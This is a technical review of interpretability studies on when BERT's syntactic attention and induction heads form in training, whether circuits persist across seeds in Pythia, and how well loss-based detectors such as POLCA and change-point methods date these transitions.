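Chen and colleagues found no significant correlation between UAS and either BLiMP accuracy or the loss across the 25 finished MultiBERTs models. If syntactic attention produces grammatical ability, one might expect models with more of it to be better at grammar. The paper reports R² values of −317 for BLiMP and −2821 for the loss. A regression line with an intercept has an R² between 0 and 1 on the data used to fit it, so these values either measure something else or contain an error. The scatter plots are better evidence and show no visible trend.

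All 25 models had presumably acquired the structure, so this result comes from comparing models with slightly more of it to models with slightly less. If grammatical ability only requires a threshold amount, small differences above it won't matter. Aoyama and Wilcox similarly conclude that the strength of the attention patterns doesn't explain how good a model's grammar eventually becomes. The missing correlation and the failure of promotion to raise BLiMP accuracy are both evidence against the idea that more structure always means more ability, but a model may still need some of it.

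#### What attention weights leave out

Attention weights are also an imperfect measure of how information moves. A head can attend strongly to a word and pass on little information from it, because the head's output also depends on the value vector at that position. Information can also move indirectly. After a few layers, the vector at "the" in "repaired the old clock" may contain information about both "repaired" and "clock". A later head can collect that information from "the" without attending to a grammatical neighbour.

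The penalty might therefore have hidden some grammatical processing from the probe instead of preventing it, which would be another reason why the suppressed models still did much better than chance. Chen and colleagues accept part of this objection, but argue that their results reflect a change in how the model represents syntax internally, even if the relevant structure is only closely associated with the attention patterns they measured.

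### Why intervene during training

Chen and colleagues' main reply to sceptics is that they intervene while the model is learning. Removing a head from a finished model can do harm only because other parts have become entangled with it. They compare such a head to a vestigial organ, like the human tailbone.

The suppressed models were trained with the penalty from the start, so they had 300,000 steps to develop another way to represent grammar. Their low BLiMP scores therefore can't come from a sudden removal of syntactic attention.

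Chen and colleagues also point to timing. When they changed the length of the suppression, the structure appeared at different steps, and the improvement on BLiMP always came after it. This makes a coincidence very unlikely, but it doesn't exclude a common cause, because a penalty on nearby attention could delay both the structure and the ability. They say they made the intervention as targeted as possible to limit side effects, but it still penalizes nearby attention. Letting the model adapt doesn't solve this either, since the penalty lasts just as long.

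Experiments on fully trained models suggest that grammatical information often has several routes. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey (2026) disrupted heads that attend from verbs to their subjects and compared the effects with those of disrupting other heads in the same way. He concludes that the syntactic information remains available through other pathways, so a head's specialisation does not prove that it performs a specialised computation. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) traced how Pythia models make verbs agree with their subjects. The models learned agreement early, at first using a diffuse collection of neurons. Some attention head must still bring information about the subject to the position where the model predicts the verb, but this result fits poorly with the idea that a few specialised heads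 must form first.

*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. It studies sentences such as "I know what the boy saw", where "what" is the object of "saw" but comes before it. Amplifying the output of three attention heads raised accuracy on BLiMP's sentences of this type, or left it unchanged where it was already near its maximum. The same change improved performance on HANS, a test designed to expose models that rely on superficial syntactic cues. These heads clearly contribute to grammatical judgements, but the experiment can't show whether a model without them would have learned to make the same judgements another way.

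### The same penalty in autoregressive models

Aoyama and Wilcox repeated the suppression experiment in autoregressive models as part of their work on human reading times. They trained three two-layer versions of GPT-2, with eight heads per layer, on 10 billion tokens. One model had no penalty, one had λ = 0.001, and one had λ = 0.01.

With the weaker penalty, UAS rose briefly and then declined almost to zero, and with the stronger one it hardly rose. From the point at which UAS rose in the unpenalised model, BLiMP accuracy was highest in that model, lower with the weaker penalty and lowest with the stronger one. This graded response is harder to attribute to chance than a single difference, though it comes from only three models. The experiment is also a useful replication, because the models differ from BERT in size, training task and attention direction. The proximity objection applies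 here too, since Aoyama and Wilcox used essentially the same kind of penalty.

Aoyama and Wilcox also trained models with a penalty on the attention pattern of induction heads. Because it is unclear which tokens in ordinary text are similar enough to count as a match, they generated random sequences of 50 to 512 tokens, repeated each one until it filled the context, and penalised attention to the token that an induction head would copy. Prefix-matching scores stayed close to zero throughout training, and the models gained less from additional context. At about 64 million tokens, when induction heads form in the unpenalised model, late tokens briefly became harder to predict than early ones. Aoyama and Wilcox suggest that copying had begun to emerge and temporarily increased the penalty.

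Aoyama and Wilcox report BLiMP accuracy for the models with the syntactic penalty and in-context learning for those with the copying penalty. Testing both sets of models on both measures would be more informative. If the syntactic penalty left in-context learning intact and the copying penalty left BLiMP accuracy intact, it would be much clearer that each penalty damages a specific ability.

They ablated finished heads for a different purpose, to test whether removing specialised heads would improve the fit to human reading times. They removed one head at a time from two small GPT-2 models and three Pythia models, at five checkpoints each. They checked whether the effect of removing a head was correlated with how syntactic its attention was, or with its prefix-matching score. With four collections of reading times, this gave 200 correlations. More than half were not significant, and none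 remained significant after a Bonferroni correction, which makes the threshold stricter in proportion to the number of tests. The correlations also tended to have opposite signs in GPT-2 and Pythia.

By contrast, the syntactic penalty during training generally improved the fit to reading times. This difference illustrates why Chen and colleagues distinguish between the two methods, since a structure can change what a model goes on to learn even if removing any single head later makes no consistent difference. But these ablations don't directly test grammatical ability, because Aoyama and Wilcox measured only how they affected the fit to reading times.

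### Comparison with the induction circuit

Researchers have also prevented induction heads from developing normally in much larger models. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht et al., 2025) trained a one-billion-parameter model with Pythia's settings for 19,900 steps, leaving out the loss on every token that an induction head could have predicted by copying (31.7% of all tokens). Those tokens stayed in the model's input, but it wasn't trained to predict them. The method is called HAPAX, after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text.

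In an ordinary model trained for comparison, 12 of the 128 heads had prefix-matching scores above 80% at some point, and they formed suddenly. The HAPAX model had one such head, which formed gradually over 1,800 steps. The HAPAX model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower at the end of training, and its in-context learning score did not jump abruptly.

The HAPAX model still learned from examples in the prompt about as well as the ordinary model. Şahin and colleagues tested both on 34 tasks in which a model can't just look up the answer in the prompt, such as naming the capital of Egypt after seeing the capitals of other countries. The HAPAX model's average accuracy was 19.5%, against 20.6% for the ordinary model. In some of these tasks, the correct answer can still appear among the examples, as when there are only a few possible labels. When the researchers excluded such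 prompts, the HAPAX model did better, with 22.1% against 15.1%. The main comparison uses one seed, but two further seeds and a model with 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results. Induction heads therefore don't have to form abruptly, or in their usual numbers, before a model can learn this kind of task from examples.

This study includes the type of control missing for BERT. Şahin and colleagues trained another model, leaving out the same number of tokens but choosing them at random. After 5,000 steps, this control model repeated random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for HAPAX. HAPAX therefore copied poorly because of which tokens were left out, not because it had fewer to learn from.

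The BERT experiment is better designed than HAPAX in another respect. HAPAX removes the incentive to copy, which weakens both the behaviour and the heads, so it can't show that one causes the other. The syntactic regulariser acts on attention and leaves the reward for predicting masked words in place, so if grammatical ability falls, the cause is a change in the model's internal structure. The closest equivalent for induction heads is Aoyama and Wilcox's copying penalty, which also acts on attention, but they tested it only in two-layer models.

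Ablation gives mixed results for induction heads as well. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports removing the strongest induction head from several small finished models. This impaired copying more than removing random heads did in OPT-125M and two Pythia models, but the effect was weak or not significant in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP in the same layer did as much damage or more.

The induction circuit is better verified than syntactic attention, mainly because researchers understand its steps well enough to predict the effect of supplying one of them, as Olsson and colleagues did with smeared keys. Researchers have no comparable account of how a head that links "themselves" to "patients" leads BERT to prefer the grammatical sentence. The training experiments are good evidence that attention to grammatical neighbours, or to nearby words more generally, contributes to grammatical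 ability in BERT-Base and in small GPT-2 models, but they don't establish that the specialised heads are necessary. The rise in UAS is therefore the safer target when BERT serves as a test case for detectors, because researchers can date it directly without assuming that it caused the improvement on BLiMP.

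## Whether the mechanisms stay the same across seeds, sizes and later training

Most of the dates given so far come from one run of each model, and researchers have usually identified the heads behind an ability at the end of training. Anyone testing a detector against such a date needs to know whether another run would go through the transition at the same time, and whether the heads in the finished model are the ones that formed then. In the Pythia models, the transition happens at the same time across runs, as far as the checkpoints can show, but some of the heads that form during it later stop performing their function and others take over.

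### Previous-token heads in different seeds

Two training runs can't be compared head by head, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping all the weights of two heads in the same layer would not change what the network computes. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) therefore distinguishes several senses in which two models can share a mechanism. For example, both may contain heads that do the same job, but those heads may appear at different times in training or in different layers.

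He examined timing and position for previous-token heads, which induction heads rely on, in nine seeds each of Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. A head's score on a sentence of *n* tokens is the average attention that each token gives to the one before it:

R = (1 / (*n* − 1)) Σ<sub>i=2…n</sub> α<sub>i,i−1</sub>.

The sentences came from ten English stories, and Trott recorded the highest score of any head at each checkpoint. In all four model sizes, this score began to rise at around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the runs explained 95% of the variance. The position of the strongest heads was much less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter model, they were in layer 3 in some seeds and in layer 4 in others, and their position varied even more between model sizes.

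The spacing of the checkpoints limits how precisely the seeds' timing can be compared. Trott used every public checkpoint up to step 1,000 and only four after it. No checkpoint falls between steps 520 and 990, so a seed whose heads formed at step 520 would look the same as one whose heads formed at step 990. His results show that the seeds change in about the same gap between checkpoints, which is enough to give a range of steps for the change.

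Trott also found that attention to the previous token rose slightly earlier, more steeply and to a higher peak in larger models. The earlier onset may partly reflect the steeper rise, because he defines onset by how fast the score grows, and a steeper curve reaches any given rate sooner, although he reports that other definitions gave the same result. The effect is small, and Aoyama and colleagues found no significant effect of size on the onset of induction heads.

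Trott measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to prediction. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) adds prefix-matching scores and a measure of copying ability at 22 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. It finds that the heads form sharply between 1 and 4 billion tokens in both models, but can't establish whether structure or function came first. One property of the previous-token head's weights, related to how the model encodes position, kept increasing slowly after the head had begun attending to the previous token, from 0.500 to 0.578.

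### Fifty runs and two outliers

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) adds nine training runs with new seeds for each of five Pythia model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. With the original runs, this makes ten seeds per size, all with Pythia's usual checkpoints. The seed changes the initial weights and how documents are packed into batches, while the text collection and training settings stay the same.

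Runs of the same size mostly reached similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests, and accuracy improved most after step 1,000. Probes for seven kinds of linguistic information, including parts of speech and syntactic relations, also began to improve at about step 1,000, and most levelled off by step 10,000. The probe curves for different model sizes had an average correlation of 0.99.

The runs agreed less on individual answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. From about step 10,000, κ was around 0.5. With four equally likely options, this means two runs choose the same answer about 63% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Runs with similar accuracy may therefore have learned different things.

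Similar timing doesn't rule out an effect of the training schedule either. All fifty runs used the same type of schedule, and van der Wal and colleagues place the end of the warm-up at about step 2,000, so induction heads in Pythia form while the learning rate is still rising. Comparing seeds can show that the timing hardly depends on the initial weights or the order of the data, but it can't show how a longer warm-up would affect it.

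#### Which runs went wrong

Van der Wal and colleagues compared final accuracy on the four tests on which all the models beat chance, and flagged any run more than two standard deviations from the average for its size. This flagged only seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model, which were also the only runs with sudden spikes in the loss. In a hidden Markov model fitted to statistics of the weights, these two runs diverged from the others well before their accuracy fell.

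The rule for flagging outliers is not very sensitive with ten runs, because it can miss two equally bad ones. If eight runs score the same on a test and two are worse by an equal amount, those two lie exactly two standard deviations below the average, and any variation among the other eight makes the gap less than two. The absence of loss spikes in the other 48 runs is better evidence that they were stable.

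The outliers do not seem to cast doubt on when the early transition happens. Both are among the nine new runs of the 410-million-parameter model, so Trott's nine seeds presumably include them, and he reports no exception to the usual timing of previous-token heads. Claims about later training are less certain. Two outliers in ten runs are compatible with a true outlier rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. PolyPythias has no extra seeds for the Pythia models with a billion parameters or more, so if the only run of such a model behaves strangely at step 60,000, there is no way to tell whether that is typical.

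Outliers are still useful for testing detectors. A detector that reports a boundary at a loss spike has found a real event, but not the formation of induction heads. Detectors are best scored on the stable runs first, then checked separately on the two unstable ones. The transition in each run should also be dated before the runs are averaged, because jumps at different steps average out into a gradual rise.

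Van der Wal and colleagues point out that if every seed forms its induction heads in the same interval between checkpoints, a detector's boundary will coincide with the heads in every seed, even if the detector responds to something else that happens at about the same time. More seeds of the same kind won't help, so they suggest intervening in training. They did not measure induction heads in each seed. Doing so at steps 256, 512, 1,000 and 2,000 would mean evaluating 200 checkpoints of fairly small models, and would show whether any run forms them outside the usual interval.

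### Circuits over 300 billion tokens

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed entire circuits for four tasks through training. A circuit here is a small set of attention heads, MLPs and the connections between them that is enough to produce a particular behaviour.

| Task | Example | What the model should prefer |
|---|---|---|
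| Indirect object identification | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | "Mary" over "John" |
| Gendered pronoun | So Paul is such a good cook, isn't | "he" over "she" |
| Greater-than | The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17 | 33 or later |
| Subject-verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet | "are" over "is" |

They looked for circuits in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, with one run per size. In larger models, up to 12 billion parameters, they measured only performance. To find a circuit, they paired each prompt with a corrupted one that reverses the right answer, such as by changing the second "John" to "Mary" in the first example. They used a gradient-based method called EAP-IG to estimate how much the model's performance would change if the signal along each connection were replaced with its value from the corrupted prompt. They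 then searched for the smallest set of connections that preserves at least 80% of the model's performance when all other connections are corrupted. The search started with at most 5% of all connections.

#### Abilities and heads appear together

Models of different sizes tended to learn each task after a similar number of tokens, and beyond a certain size they learned no faster. The models with 6.9 billion and 12 billion parameters even learned indirect object identification more slowly than those with 410 million to 2.8 billion. Once a model had learned a task, it rarely became much worse at it.

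The heads that the circuits use appeared at similar points in training across models. In most models, induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens, and the greater-than ability followed immediately. Successor heads, which raise the probability of the next item in a sequence such as "Thursday, Friday", appeared at about the same time. Name-mover heads, which copy the correct name in the first task, emerged between 2 and 8 billion tokens, as the models improved on that task or just before. Tigges and colleagues are reasonably sure that these heads caused the improvements, because the heads contribute most to the finished circuits.

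This coincidence is less impressive because, at each checkpoint, they added up the scores of only the heads in the circuit at that checkpoint. They note that circuits found while a model is still bad at a task are generally not meaningful. A head that formed well before the ability might therefore be counted only after the ability had appeared and the search could find the head. Establishing whether the heads or the ability came first would require scoring every head at every checkpoint, whether or not it was in a circuit.

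#### Heads change while the algorithm persists

Individual heads did not keep their roles, though performance on the tasks remained stable. In Pythia-160M, one head in layer 4 became a name-mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion. A head in layer 5 was the main successor head for most of training but lost this function towards the end, just as a head in layer 11 gained it.

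Tigges and colleagues asked whether the model still solved the first task in the same way after such changes. In the circuit at the end of training, induction heads detect that "John" has occurred before. In most model sizes, duplicate-token heads, which attend to an earlier copy of the current token, also detect this. S-inhibition heads use this information to direct the name-mover heads away from "John". The name-mover heads then copy "Mary" to the output, while copy-suppression heads lower the probability of "John".

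For each step, the researchers calculated what share of the effect came from the expected kind of head. For example, if the absolute effects of all earlier heads on the name-movers add up to 2.0 and the S-inhibition heads account for 1.4, their share is 70%. If the model switched to another algorithm, unexpected heads would account for more of the effect and the share would drop.

The shares did not shift dramatically after the circuit formed. Tigges and colleagues measured them at every later checkpoint of Pythia-160M and at about a third of the checkpoints in the larger models. Most shares were above 50%, and the name-mover and copy-suppression heads accounted for more than 70% of the final step. The algorithm also looked similar in all the model sizes that learned the task, except that Pythia-160M did not use duplicate-token heads.

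This is good evidence that the general plan of the circuit persists, though it would not reveal every change. The criterion for the first step is lenient, because an upstream head counts as an induction or duplicate-token head if its score is above average and its attention pattern looks right. In steps where the classified heads' share is 50 to 70%, unclassified heads do a large part of the computation, and they could change without affecting the result.

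The complete set of heads and MLPs in a circuit was also less stable than its algorithm. The set fluctuated most in the two smallest models, and in the pronoun task it sometimes changed considerably late in training. Larger models needed more components for the same task. Tigges and colleagues caution that they studied only simple tasks and a single family of models, and that harder tasks may allow more varied solutions.

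### Turnover among induction heads

The same question arises for induction heads themselves. Xu examined it in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE by screening every head separately at up to ten checkpoints per model. He compared the heads that passed when the circuit first formed with those that passed at the end, using the Jaccard index:

J = heads in both sets / heads in at least one set.

The index is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with no heads in common. Values in between need careful interpretation, as two invented cases show.

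| Early heads | Final heads | In both | In at least one | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | b, c | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |
| a | a, b, c | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |

In the first case, one of the two early heads is gone. In the second, the only early head remains, and there are now two others.

Xu reports an overlap of 0.33 for Pythia 1B, 0.33 for OLMo 1B and 0.29 for OLMoE. OLMo is like the second case, because heads joined the circuit but none dropped out. In Pythia, some early heads did drop out, and Xu's other figures for this model would fit five early heads and three final ones, with two in common.

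Some of the heads that stopped counting as induction heads had been very strong. The two most selective early heads in OLMoE fell from 165 and 156 to 3 and 1, far below Xu's threshold of 50. A head in Pythia 1B that was not an induction head when the induction heads formed reached 113 by the end of training. The overlap depends somewhat on the threshold, but stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 for thresholds from 30 to 100.

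Random fluctuation around the threshold can't explain such large changes. That explanation also fits poorly with the results for attention sinks, which Xu identified with the same kind of screen. The number of sinks grew from 7 to 63 in Pythia, from 11 to 202 in OLMo and from 4 to 176 in OLMoE, and no head stopped being a sink after becoming one.

Yin and Steinhardt provide independent support, using a different way of scoring heads. The heads that became function-vector heads had at first scored about as high on induction as dedicated induction heads, and no function-vector head became an induction head.

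#### Removing the heads that dropped out

A head may stop showing the induction pattern and still contribute to copying. Xu therefore removed groups of heads and measured how often the model predicted the correct token in his artificial sequences. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Heads removed | When the circuit formed | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, heads that dropped out | −10.2 | +0.3 |
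| Pythia 1B, final circuit | – | −3.8 |
| OLMoE, heads that dropped out | −10.3 | −4.0 |
| OLMoE, heads that joined later | −1.7 | −4.3 |

The heads that dropped out in Pythia mattered a great deal at first but did not matter by the end, when all of them had become attention sinks. In OLMoE, the heads that dropped out still mattered as a group, and Xu attributes the difference to what each head had become. One had become a sink, and removing it had almost no effect (−0.3 points). Another had become a duplicate-token head, and removing it still caused a 3.1-point drop, although its induction selectivity had fallen to 1.

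Xu's explanation is that detecting an earlier copy of the current token is a step in the induction circuit. This is true of the position-based variant that Olsson and colleagues observed in GPT-2, but not of the standard circuit. Xu did not trace how these duplicate-token heads affect the output, and OLMoE is the only model he studied in which induction heads turned into them.

His screen can miss heads that affect accuracy. One head in OLMoE was a duplicate-token head throughout training and never came close to passing as an induction head, yet removing it lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads in the same layer. The heads that pass the screen are therefore not the complete causal circuit, and the overlap of about a third describes only the part the screen can detect. Many weaker heads also fall below the threshold of 50. In Pythia 1B, between 20 and 43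 heads had more induction selectivity than 99% of random comparisons, but only a few passed the threshold.

The intact models in the ablation tests also had low accuracy. At the end of training, they got only about 4–5% of these predictions right, so a 4-point drop removes almost all of their accuracy. At formation they must have got at least 10% right, because removing the heads lowered accuracy by that much. The ability to copy therefore seems to have fallen by half or more on Xu's own test, although he describes it as stable. Perhaps one repeated token among 256 random ones has little influence on the predictions of a more fully trained model. Xu's single-author preprint covers one seed per model, and he expects the heads that drop out to vary between runs. The turnover is much better supported, since Yin and Steinhardt, as well as Tigges and colleagues, found heads changing roles in other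 Pythia models.

### A head, a circuit or a function

These results favour dating a function from when any head in the model first performs it. Dating a particular head makes little sense across seeds, because the corresponding head may be in another layer or may not exist. Even within one run, a head that was important at the transition may have become an attention sink by the end of training, so picking heads from the finished model and tracing them back would miss it.

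The date assigned to a circuit can vary greatly depending on when one considers the circuit complete. In Pythia 1B, the first head passed Xu's threshold by 2.1 billion tokens, but the last head of the final circuit passed it only by 80 billion. In OLMo 1B, the last head passed it only at the end of training. These later dates reflect a slow reorganisation, which a detector of abrupt transitions would not be expected to find.

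One can find when induction appears in training by tracking the highest prefix-matching score in the model at each checkpoint, whichever head it belongs to. This maximum can be large by chance, especially in a model with hundreds of heads, so one should compare it with the highest score for randomly chosen positions. One can use UAS the same way for syntactic attention by reselecting the best head for each relation at every checkpoint.

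Knowing when the function appeared doesn't show that the heads caused the behaviour at that time. Testing this requires identifying the heads that perform the function at the first checkpoint after the transition and removing them from that checkpoint, because the heads identified in the finished model may be a different set.

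## How well loss and accuracy curves locate the two transitions

The simplest detectors use only a model's outputs: its loss, its accuracy on a test, or the text it generates. They work on any runnable checkpoint and require no theory of what attention heads do. The prefix-matching score and UAS come from attention weights, which these detectors don't use, so they can supply reference dates for checking the detectors. Researchers have rarely compared a detector's dates with these reference dates. They usually plot the detector's result next to a transition, or apply the detector to a run in which nobody measured either reference structure.

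### Scoring a detector against a date bracket

The reference date and the tolerance should be fixed before anyone runs the detector. The target is the first checkpoint after the onset, which is the upper end of the date bracket. With a tolerance of one checkpoint, a boundary is a hit if it falls on the target or on either neighbouring checkpoint. The delay is the number of tokens from the target to the boundary, and it is negative if the boundary comes before the target. If no boundary falls within the tolerance, the detector has missed the transition.

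False alarms are harder to count, because a boundary far from the target may mark some other real change. Researchers can count them properly only in runs where they know the transition didn't happen. One-layer transformers, which never form induction heads, provide such runs for that transition, and BERT models trained with the syntactic penalty provide them for syntactic attention.

Suppose a run has 18 checkpoints and the target isn't at either end. Three of the 18 count as hits, so a single boundary placed at random succeeds 17% of the time. For *k* distinct random boundaries among *n* checkpoints, of which *w* count as hits, the chance of at least one hit is

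P = 1 − C(*n* − *w*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* checkpoints from *n*. Three boundaries succeed 44% of the time and five succeed 65% of the time, so a single match proves little.

Even this calculation makes most detectors look better than they are, because it treats all checkpoints as equally likely. Most curves change fastest early in training, and detectors tend to place their boundaries there. In a Pythia run, a boundary drawn at random from all training steps has a 0.3% chance of falling between steps 512 and 1,000, compared with 5.6% if it is drawn from a logarithmic scale. It's safer to measure how often the same detector hits the target on a smooth curve with no event in it.

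### The average loss

A more elaborate detector should at least locate the transitions better than the average loss does. In Olsson and colleagues' small models, a detector would find the right window for induction heads from the bump in the loss, but the loss curves have other irregularities. All the curves deviate slightly at about 5 billion tokens, where the researchers reduced weight decay, and the curve for the six-layer model with MLPs has a spike that they could not explain. A detector that returned the three most abrupt changes might well include both of these.

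In BERT, a detector would likewise find the rise in UAS from the steep drop in the loss. But it would also report a boundary at about step 6,000 in the models where Chen and colleagues suppressed syntactic attention, even though SAS never formed abruptly in those models. A drop in the loss alone therefore doesn't identify the structure.

Splitting the loss by position in the text makes it much more specific. Before the transition, the loss in Olsson and colleagues' models largely stops improving after about the 50th token, while afterwards it keeps improving well beyond that point. The in-context learning score summarizes this change in one number. On Pythia, the score rises most steeply in the same interval between checkpoints to which Aoyama and Wilcox date the induction heads. It therefore locates the transition with no measurable delay, which is the closest thing to a scored success for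 an output-only measure. But the score only measures the use of earlier text, so it tests for one suspected ability and is not a general search for stages.

### The turn in per-token losses

Olsson and colleagues also used a method that doesn't require choosing positions. They recorded the loss on the same 10,000 tokens, each from a different text, at every snapshot. Each snapshot is then a point in a 10,000-dimensional space, and a training run is a path through it.

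Principal component analysis reduces such a path to a two-dimensional plot. It finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation. The plot shows each snapshot's position along these two directions. Because Olsson and colleagues analysed several models together, models with very different weights appear in the same plot.

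The path of a model's losses on different kinds of tokens can turn even when the average loss falls steadily. Suppose half the tokens are ordinary and half can be predicted by copying. Over one interval, the loss falls by 0.5 on the ordinary tokens and 0.1 on the copyable ones. Over the next, it falls by 0.1 and 0.6. The average loss falls by 0.30 and then 0.35, a difference that is hard to notice, but the path turns by 69 degrees when the two losses are plotted against each other.

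In models with more than one layer, the path turns abruptly while induction heads form. The one-layer model has no such turn. This control matters because principal component analysis can produce a turn by itself. In the invented run, where fifty abilities form one after another at equal intervals, the path is close to a parabola that turns exactly halfway through training, although nothing special happens there. That turn is gradual, whereas the published ones look abrupt, so the artefact is unlikely to fully explain them.

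Olsson and colleagues used the slope of the in-context learning score to choose a window, and observed that the path turned inside it. Both the window and the path come from losses, so only the prefix-matching scores provide a separate check. The window is also wide, covering about 2 billion of the 10 billion training tokens in the small models, so a turn at a random point would fall inside it about a fifth of the time. The agreement across many models makes coincidence unlikely, but Olsson and colleagues did not use the turn to detect the transition or measure how accurately it could do so.

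One result also suggests that this kind of change in the losses isn't unique to induction heads. In the six-layer model without MLPs, one head that developed in the second half of training was not an induction head, but removing it changed the per-token losses much as reversing the transition would.

To score the method, someone could calculate the angle between successive stretches of the path in all 10,000 dimensions and take the sharpest turn as the boundary. The 200 snapshots of each small model are close enough together for this. The full-scale models have only 14 or 15 snapshots, so with a tolerance of one snapshot on each side, a random boundary would count as correct about 20% of the time.

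### Splitting the loss by example and direction

Because one token may depend on several abilities, Kangaslahti and colleagues split the loss by weight direction as well as by token. They call the method POLCA, for projection-oriented loss change allocation. At intervals during training, they find the direction in weight space along which the loss curves most sharply, leaving out directions already in their set. They then approximate the change in loss on a token *x* between two checkpoints as

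ΔL(*x*) ≈ Σ<sub>b</sub> *g*<sub>b</sub>(*x*) *m*<sub>b</sub>,

where *m*<sub>b</sub> is how far the weights moved along direction *b*, and *g*<sub>b</sub>(*x*) is the slope of the token's loss in that direction. The full method adds a correction for curvature.

For example, suppose the weights move by 0.1 along one direction, where the slope is −3, and by 0.2 along another, where the slope is +1. The contributions are −0.3 and +0.2, so the token's loss falls by only 0.1, which hides the larger improvement along the first direction. Kangaslahti and colleagues add up these contributions over training and cluster the resulting curves separately for each direction.

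The researchers tested the method on a three-layer model with 9 million parameters, trained for 10,000 steps to add three-digit numbers. Some output digits depend on a carry from the column to the right, so they checked whether any cluster consisted mainly of tokens that need a carry. They also measured what share of the clusters had a break after step 1,000, when the average loss was already flat.

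| What was clustered | Highest share of carries in a cluster | Clusters with a break after step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Each token's loss | 51% | 0% |
| Loss split by individual weights | 79% | 1.9% |
| POLCA with random directions | 90% | 3.1% |
| POLCA with high-curvature directions | 97% | 35.5% |

In random additions, nearly half of the tens and hundreds digits involve a carry, so the 51% in the top row is hardly better than chance. The other results are good evidence that splitting by direction recovers an ability that can't be seen in the loss on each token.

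The last column is less conclusive because Kangaslahti and colleagues date breaks with the maximum-acceleration rule, which returns a step even for a curve without a break. They also print the rule without the sign change needed for a falling loss, so a fall that begins before step 1,000 could count as a later one. Noise alone is unlikely to have produced the 35.5%, since the figure for random directions is low, but the 35.5% doesn't mean that a third of the clusters changed abruptly.

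The second test used a three-layer model with 40 million parameters, trained on 115 million tokens of English Wikipedia. Of 30 directions, 26 lowered the loss overall, and 22 of those had at least one cluster that simple part-of-speech patterns could describe. One cluster contained "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Clustering the ordinary losses found little more than the continuation of nouns split into several tokens, and the breaks occurred only very early in training.

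Kangaslahti and colleagues mention induction heads and BERT's syntactic attention as background but measured neither, so POLCA has no score on either transition. Their Wikipedia run could provide one for induction heads. It used batches of 64 sequences of 128 tokens, for which the formula of Aoyama and colleagues predicts that induction heads start to form at about step 6,100 of 14,000. The formula leaves out the learning rate, which was very low in this run, so the heads may have formed later or not at all. Prefix-matching scores would show whether and when they formed, and one could then look for a cluster of repeated tokens with a breakthrough at the same time. The automatic labels would not identify this cluster, because they describe only a token and the three before it, while induction can depend on a token a hundred positions back.

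The method is also hard to apply to public checkpoints. The approximation works when the weights move only a little between measurements. Kangaslahti and colleagues measured the losses every 20 steps in the addition model and every 200 in the Wikipedia model. In Pythia, most of the rise in prefix matching happens between two consecutive checkpoints that are 488 steps apart.

### Change points in grammar scores

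Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, applied standard change-point detection to each of BLiMP's 67 categories. They trained a 125-million-parameter model with Meta's OPT architecture on 100 million words for 30,800 steps, using one seed. At each checkpoint, they calculated the perplexity of every sentence, which is *e* raised to the average loss per token, and tracked

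gap = log Σ PPL(acceptable) − log Σ PPL(unacceptable).

A negative gap means the model predicts the acceptable sentences better overall. This measure is continuous, but unusual sentences can strongly affect the sums. One sentence with a perplexity of 100,000 adds as much as 200 sentences with a perplexity of 500.

In 34 categories the average gap favoured the acceptable sentences both early and late in training, and in nine it did so only late. In the other 24 it favoured the unacceptable ones in both periods. Manna and colleagues then dated the change in each category with two detectors. Their version of CUSUM, a test based on cumulative sums, picks the checkpoint where the average gap before it differs most from the average gap after it. The other detector, from the ruptures software library, looks for a change in the whole distribution of values.

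| BLiMP category | CUSUM | ruptures |
|---|---|---|
| Causative verbs | 30,000 | 8,200 |
| Questions out of embedded questions ("wh-islands") | 350 | 9,750 |
| Superlative quantifiers, second set | 24,000 | 4,900 |

Such large disagreements are common in their results, and both detectors have a likely weakness. If the gap changes linearly across checkpoints, the CUSUM difference is the same at every split, so the date depends only on noise. Noise is also more likely to put the date near either end of the series, because an average of few checkpoints varies more. With 50 checkpoints, splitting after the third gives a difference about twice as noisy as splitting in the middle. Many of the CUSUM dates do fall at step 1,250 or earlier, or at step 20,000 or later. The ruptures dates all fall on just five checkpoints between steps 3,450 and 9,750, possibly because the library considers only every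 fifth data point by default.

Manna and colleagues conclude that grammatical structure forms in a critical phase that culminates around steps 5,000 to 7,000. The ruptures dates are roughly compatible with this, but only two of the CUSUM dates fall in that range. They also report that CUSUM dates differ significantly between the three groups of categories (p = 0.0006). This comparison is partly circular, because they formed the groups by comparing the early and late values of the same gap.

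The timing may not generalise either. The listed warm-up lasts 32,000 steps, longer than the run, so the learning rate was apparently still rising when training ended.

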